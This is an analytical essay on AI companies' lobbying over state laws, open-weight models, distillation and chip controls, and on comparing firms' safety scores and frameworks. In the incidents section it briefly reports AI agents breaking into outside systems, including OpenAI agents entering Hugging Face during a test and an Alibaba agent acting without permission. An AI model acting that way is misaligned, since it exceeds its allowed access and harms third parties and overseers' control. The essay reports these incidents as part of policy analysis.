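In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws specific to AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly lobbied for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. It would have blocked many state rules on uses of AI as well as rules on models, so it was broader than a company that objected only to model-level regulation needed.

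Supporters failed again that autumn when they tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July 2026. As late as September, the administration and six AI companies were still saying that a federal safety law might eventually make sense.

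### The political funds

Leading the Future, the industry's largest political fund, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. It supports candidates who favor light national rules over state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta had put $65 million into its own funds by February 2026, mainly for state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

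These sums date from before the main midterm campaigns, so the final totals are probably higher. Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

At that point the two funds opposed to strict rules had over nine times as much money as Anthropic had given the other side. The funds don't represent only companies that want cheap models, since Brockman helps run a company that sells expensive ones.

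### The fight over Chinese open models

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that the Commerce Department had previously weighed putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a license. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped these plans in 2025, but some of those officials had since left.

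The day before the report, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' unnamed sources said that every three to five months the labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had stolen American technology. He said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

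On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter signed by 25 companies and organizations from most parts of the industry.

| Main business | First signers |
|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell |
| Cloud, business software and security | Microsoft, IBM, Box, ServiceNow, Palantir, CrowdStrike, Telnyx |
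| Developers that release open weights | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection |
| Hosting or ranking models | Hugging Face, Arena |
| Applications | Perplexity, Replit |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital |
| Nonprofits and associations | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, American Innovators Network |
| Mining | Mariana Minerals |

Microsoft helped organize the letter, and none of the signers sold access to a closed frontier model at the time. They never mentioned China. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing and shared training data. They also argued for openness on safety grounds and defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. The defense of distillation mattered a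 great deal to the companies trying to catch up.

Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but did so over the following weekend. It had 77 signers within days (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 2026) and 235, including Amazon, by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic was by then the only leading American lab that hadn't signed.

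OpenAI's signature was a change of emphasis, since in March 2025 it had suggested that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that created security risks. Forlini's commercial explanation is that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can sell. Weeks earlier, export controls had forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. A government with the power to ban Kimi K3 could later use that power against an American model.

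### What Anthropic asked for instead

Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would do little against terrorists or foreign armies, which don't follow American business rules.

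He also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities could be exempt. He thought testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from chip controls, which hold back Chinese competitors, from limits on distillation, which make its models harder to copy, and from compulsory tests, which cost small competitors proportionally more. If testing a model cost $10 million, that would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026, but half of all the money Sapiens AI had raised when its model entered the world's top 14. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI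 models* says it is awkward for AI companies to criticize distillation after facing lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such lawsuit.

Still, a self-interested proposal can be a good one. Amodei's tests would also apply to Anthropic, and the company with the best model loses more sales from a month's delay than a follower with few customers does. He also argues that tests should settle how dangerous open models are, which is sounder than the signers' confidence that openness favors defenders.

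### Meta's requests on distillation and early access

In the August 10 essay on Meta's site, Mark Zuckerberg asked the government to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He wanted American developers to be free to distill other models and to face fewer restrictions on their training data. He opposed limits on foreign open models but supported export controls on chips.

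These requests suit Meta. Its models trail Anthropic's, so it has more to gain from copying leaders than to lose from being copied. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors but do little harm to Meta, which can buy chips freely. Nvidia has much more reason to object because it sells the chips.

Zuckerberg proposed giving officials copies of unfinished models, known as training checkpoints, as an alternative to a fixed review before each release. A company that values a two-month lead would lose half of it to a one-month review. However, a checkpoint may lack abilities that the finished model has. Officials could use it to prepare defenses, but they would still need to test the final version to know whether its safeguards worked.

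### What the government did

The dispute led to no new restrictions on open models. In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for review before release. The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models already released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation.

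Anthropic got more of what it wanted on chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, even if the data center is outside China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restricts chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

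The labs took their own steps against distillation. Distillers are hard to stop because they use large numbers of fake accounts, and a company often can't identify them until they have already copied a lot. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method that had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning.

US chip curbs and defenses against distillation appear to be slowing Chinese AI developers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better defenses against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

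Limits on chips and copying could make models less interchangeable. If only Moonshot's releases narrowed the gap, and each started 64 days behind the closed models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the lag would average about five months with releases every six months and about eight months with yearly releases. Other developers might also narrow the gap, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November. But the limits could still do more to restore the closed labs' pricing power than the ban that Anthropic disclaimed.

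### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, six companies signed a safety agreement with Trump. The signers were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

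Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
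- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start".

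The accord creates no legal duties, and as Gan points out, it has no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticizes the accord for letting companies define the scope of their own oversight. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The promise to monitor deployed models also means little for open-weight models such as Muse Spark Open, which Meta released about two weeks later.

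Yet the accord places its duties on model developers, not on particular uses. Meta and Nvidia accepted those duties once they were voluntary and the companies could interpret them themselves. Their objection to model-level regulation may therefore have more to do with who enforces the duties than with the fact that they fall on developers.

### Does expected profit predict what a firm asks for?

The first 25 signatures are weaker evidence that it does than they seem. Closed frontier labs are rare, so 25 names drawn at random from the 235 on the August list would have about an 80% chance of including neither OpenAI nor Google. It is more informative that both companies stayed out at first and then signed despite selling closed models.

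A wider comparison of what companies earn money from and what they have asked for gives a mixed result.

| Company | What its income would predict | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Defend open models, which run largely on its chips | Led the campaign for the letter |
| Meta | Resist duties on developers and protect distillation | Did both, but accepted SB 53 |
| Microsoft | Defend open models, despite its stake in OpenAI | Helped lead the letter, but also signed the EU code |
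| Mistral | Resist duties on open models | Lobbied against EU model rules, then signed the code |
| OpenAI | Resist duties on itself and favor limits on open rivals | Opposed SB 1047, suggested banning risky Chinese models, then signed the letter |
| Google | Resist duties on itself, with mixed interests in open models | Opposed SB 1047 and signed both the EU code and the letter |
| Anthropic | Resist duties on itself and favor limits on rivals | Sought limits on chips and distillation, but also supported duties on itself |

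Profit best predicts a firm's position on a rule when the rule would mainly affect others. Nvidia gains from open models in particular because Google and Amazon can run closed models on their own chips. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome". Anthropic's requests on chips and distillation fit the pattern just as well.

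Profit is a weaker predictor of a company's lobbying when a rule would bind the company itself. Anthropic has supported several such rules, including SB 53 and compulsory testing. It might expect them to hurt its rivals more, or to reassure cautious business customers, so its support doesn't prove that it is acting in the public interest. But OpenAI sells to many of the same customers and opposed SB 1047, so the companies' business models can't fully explain the difference. Their managers' beliefs about the dangers of AI probably explain some of it.

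Employees don't always share their company's position. On July 28, 1,324 people who worked at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, petitioned the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Meta employees signed the petition less than two weeks before Zuckerberg warned against delaying American releases by even a month.

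Companies that sell cheap models arguably have the most to gain from a rule that binds everyone, because their margins are too thin to pay for safeguards that rivals skip. But a national rule protects them only if customers can't switch to a Chinese host or download the weights. Companies that defend both options are therefore helping customers avoid such rules, which makes the rules more expensive for the companies to accept.

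## Do firms that expect interchangeable models do less safety work?

Anthropic and OpenAI have the best safety records in published comparisons, and most companies that give models away or sell them cheaply score much lower. If the hope of a decisive prize were the main thing that made companies careless, Anthropic and OpenAI should have some of the worst records. But these comparisons measure what companies write down better than they measure danger, and the companies differ in many ways besides what they expect to win.

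### Two sets of scores

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. They also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), though not every expert graded every area. The experts could weigh the 37 indicators as they chose. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

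The Index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores both and ten other companies, but only on their safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers describe how they will find and control catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100%, and a definite commitment earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks.

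| Company | Index score, 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Framework score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | No framework |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | No framework |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No framework |
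| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No framework |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 18% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32 on the Index. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which have all relied on open weights or low prices, average 0.77. xAI and DeepSeek are hard to classify. xAI competes near the frontier but also promotes its models as good value, and the Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in the Index for its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". If both firms count as seeking a decisive prize, the gap between the two groups falls from 1.54 points to 0.76.

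The framework scores separate the two outlooks less clearly. Microsoft and Amazon are only two points behind Google DeepMind, and Meta is one point ahead of it. On governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, Microsoft scored 24% and Amazon 22%, about twice Google DeepMind's 11%. The clear gap is between Anthropic and OpenAI and the other firms.

Even the leading companies' safety frameworks are vague. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the 12 include capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company promises more safety measures. But Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score only 51% overall.

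### What Meta's framework commits it to

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Staff first test a model without its safeguards. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then rate it as moderate, high or critical risk. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes Meta has described. Meta may release such a model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. A model is critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it would make one possible in a way Meta can't prevent.

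To rate a model's hacking risk, for instance, testers give it simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high risk and holds the release until testers have run harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

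Meta tests open releases more strictly than models it hosts. Testers also have to consider attackers who retrain the model, not just those who send it requests, and they train it on dangerous subjects themselves to find the upper limit of what it can do. This rule is sensible, and applied strictly it would block many open releases, because refusals can't reduce a model's risk to moderate if an attacker can train them away.

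Meta's example of an acceptable result is much less strict. On a test about biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each of a set of typical attacks. If attempts were independent, someone using an attack that the model resisted 40% of the time would have a 99% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in five tries.

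The framework is also unclear about what Meta should compare a model with. It covers only catastrophes that nobody could cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's equally dangerous open model would not justify releasing another. But the framework defines uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, as comparisons between the model's users and people who already have other AI models. Under that definition, the rival's model would count in favor of the release.

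### How the framework changed

The first version, from February 2025, prescribed "Stop" for critical risk and "Do not release" for high risk. The 2026 version replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Even at critical risk, Meta has to secure the model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

Other changes made the framework stricter. A model now counts as dangerous if it substantially contributes to a catastrophe, whereas the main test used to be whether it "uniquely" enabled one. Meta also added loss of control as a risk and named the executives responsible. It promised a report on each frontier model, which it has to update when the model moves from a closed release to an open one.

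The new version is dated April 7, the day before Meta launched Muse Spark. Before Meta added safeguards, the model met the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Under the old wording, Meta would not release a high-risk model. The change looks bad, although Muse Spark might not have counted as high risk under the old test, which was harder to meet.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". Meta did become more rigorous about finding and reporting dangers, but it also gave itself more freedom to continue after finding them.

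### The promised board review

Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer, who leads the group that builds the models, also decides whether they are safe enough to release. The board of directors oversees compliance in general, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized the board's lack of power over releases.

In August, Mark Zuckerberg wrote on Meta's site that he shouldn't be the sole decision-maker. He said the company was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. This would be an improvement, because the directors don't have a launch date to meet.

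However, the essay doesn't specify whether the directors review a release before launch, can stop it if it fails the criteria, or will publish their findings. Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled", so directors who blocked an important model could lose their seats.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic has the highest scores in both comparisons, but it has withdrawn one of the industry's most demanding promises. It had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangers, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

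This reasoning is coherent, especially for a company that expects the leader to gain a lasting advantage. But it removes the promise to pause when it would matter most. A developer is most likely to want to skip a pause when a rival is close behind, and frontier developers nearly always have a rival close behind. One of the Index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

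Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The four companies have different business models and say different things about whether leads last, so belief in a decisive prize can't be the only cause of these changes.

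Belief in the prize may still explain why the leading labs do so much safety research while resisting delay. Suppose a team of 1,000 safety researchers costs $1 billion a year. Summit, the hypothetical prize-seeker, can easily afford the team but will be very reluctant to wait for its results, because it thinks a month's delay would cost $40 billion. Staple, the hypothetical seller of cheap models, would have to spend two-thirds of its annual profit on the same team, but a month's delay would cost it only $50 million.

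### More safety work on more dangerous systems

The companies with the best safety scores also build the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50. A company with a model that can do this needs much better safeguards than one whose model can't.

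Suppose that, without safeguards, a leading lab's model would have a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster in a given year, and that the lab's safeguards prevent four-fifths of that risk, leaving 0.4%. A follower's weaker model starts at 0.2%, and its safeguards prevent only a fifth of the risk, leaving 0.16%. The leader's model is still more dangerous, even though the leader does far more safety work. But if the follower matches the leader's abilities six months later without improving its safeguards, its risk rises to 1.6%. The leader's work on capabilities may therefore create dangers that its own safety work does not prevent.

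OpenAI and Anthropic received relatively good grades for risk assessment, but both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents broke into outside systems. Reviewers credited OpenAI with testing its models for a broad range of dangers, and its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of that kind.

Incident counts are a poor basis for comparing companies, though, because a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither. Alibaba also had an agent act without permission, and the Index's reviewers thought the company handled it properly. DeepSeek and Mistral may have had fewer such incidents, or may have noticed or disclosed fewer.

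The leaders' safety work also has gaps where the danger may be greatest. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helped people carry out harmful tasks. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it said those tests finished after staff had been using the model widely for some time. It later tightened its rules on internal use for GPT-6 Astra. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people, Anthropic and OpenAI earned a D+, Google DeepMind earned a D, and the other six companies failed.

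Misuse by customers is another gap. The reviewers criticized Anthropic's military work, including a reported link between its AI and a strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that a human had made the final decision. Anthropic lost a contract because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions.

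### What else could explain the scores

Capability is the most obvious alternative explanation. On Artificial Analysis' index in the fall of 2026, Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's, followed by Google's and then the best Meta model tested. The four companies' safety scores fall in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. A developer with a more capable model has more dangers to test for and more to report. But this doesn't excuse the lowest scores, because DeepSeek and Z.ai release models only months behind the frontier, and reviewers found very little risk assessment to grade at either company.

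Company size explains less of the difference in scores. Microsoft and Amazon are among the world's richest companies, yet their frameworks scored about half as high as Anthropic's. Lack of money can't explain that, though it may partly explain Mistral's results. Microsoft and Amazon might reasonably leave much of the testing to the labs whose models they resell, although both also train their own.

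A company's country is harder to separate from its outlook. All the Chinese companies in the Index rely on open weights or low prices, so there is no closed Chinese lab to compare them with. Chinese companies also tend to follow government rules instead of publishing their own policies. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to make the grading fairer, but one reviewer still described Z.ai's deference to the government as "complete passivity". Mistral, which is French, and xAI, which is American, also scored low.

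The law affects what companies publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the European code of practice only requires companies to give theirs to the EU's AI Office. Mistral, which signed the code, could therefore have a framework that the public can't see. SB 53 also fines developers that violate their own frameworks, which encourages them to keep their promises but also to make vague ones.

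The scoring rewards publication. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It couldn't grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Its indicators include whether a company completed the institute's own survey and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

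The grades for current harms depend more on how models perform in tests, so they are a partial check on how much of the gap comes from disclosure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a C there, and Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C-. In risk assessment, which depends heavily on disclosure, the two American labs got a C+ and the two Chinese companies got an F. Differences in disclosure therefore probably explain a good part of the gap, but they can't explain all of it, because DeepSeek and Mistral also did badly on the safety tests.

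Companies also choose which outsiders to cooperate with. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote reports on their own models for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), but the researchers had to compile the reports on Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Anthropic still earned the highest grade for information sharing in the Index.

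### Meta before and after its change of strategy

Meta's change of strategy allows a before-and-after comparison of a company with the same country, founder and advertising business. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December, when Llama 4 was still Meta's main model. By the summer edition, Meta had launched Muse Spark, a closed model.

| Area | Meta in December 2025 | Meta in summer 2026 |
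|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |
| Overall score | 1.10 | 1.32 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta raised its overall score. It closed about 30% of its gap with Google DeepMind. It also moved from sixth place to fourth, but xAI and Z.ai fell so far that Meta would have come fourth with its old score.

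The gains came mostly from testing and paperwork, while Meta's grade for current harms fell. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain part of that fall, but they didn't lower the grades of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One reviewer pointed to Meta's record on children's safety. Changing a record of harm takes longer than publishing a better framework, which a company can do within months.

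These results fit the idea that companies do more safety work when they pursue the frontier, but they can't show that Meta's expectations caused the improvement. Meta's models became much more capable over the same period, and new laws in California and elsewhere gave it other reasons to publish. The first score also came six months after Meta had set up its superintelligence group, so it isn't a clean baseline. The 0.22-point change is also small compared with those of xAI and DeepSeek, whose scores each fell by more than half a point between editions.

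Meta's return to open weights in August would be a second test, but the summer Index doesn't cover it because evidence collection ended in June. If giving models away led Meta to do less safety work, its testing and reporting should have worsened after the return. The evidence so far is mixed. Zuckerberg promised the board review in the essay announcing the return. Meta's full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open was not ready at the release, but its report on the closed Muse Spark was also late.
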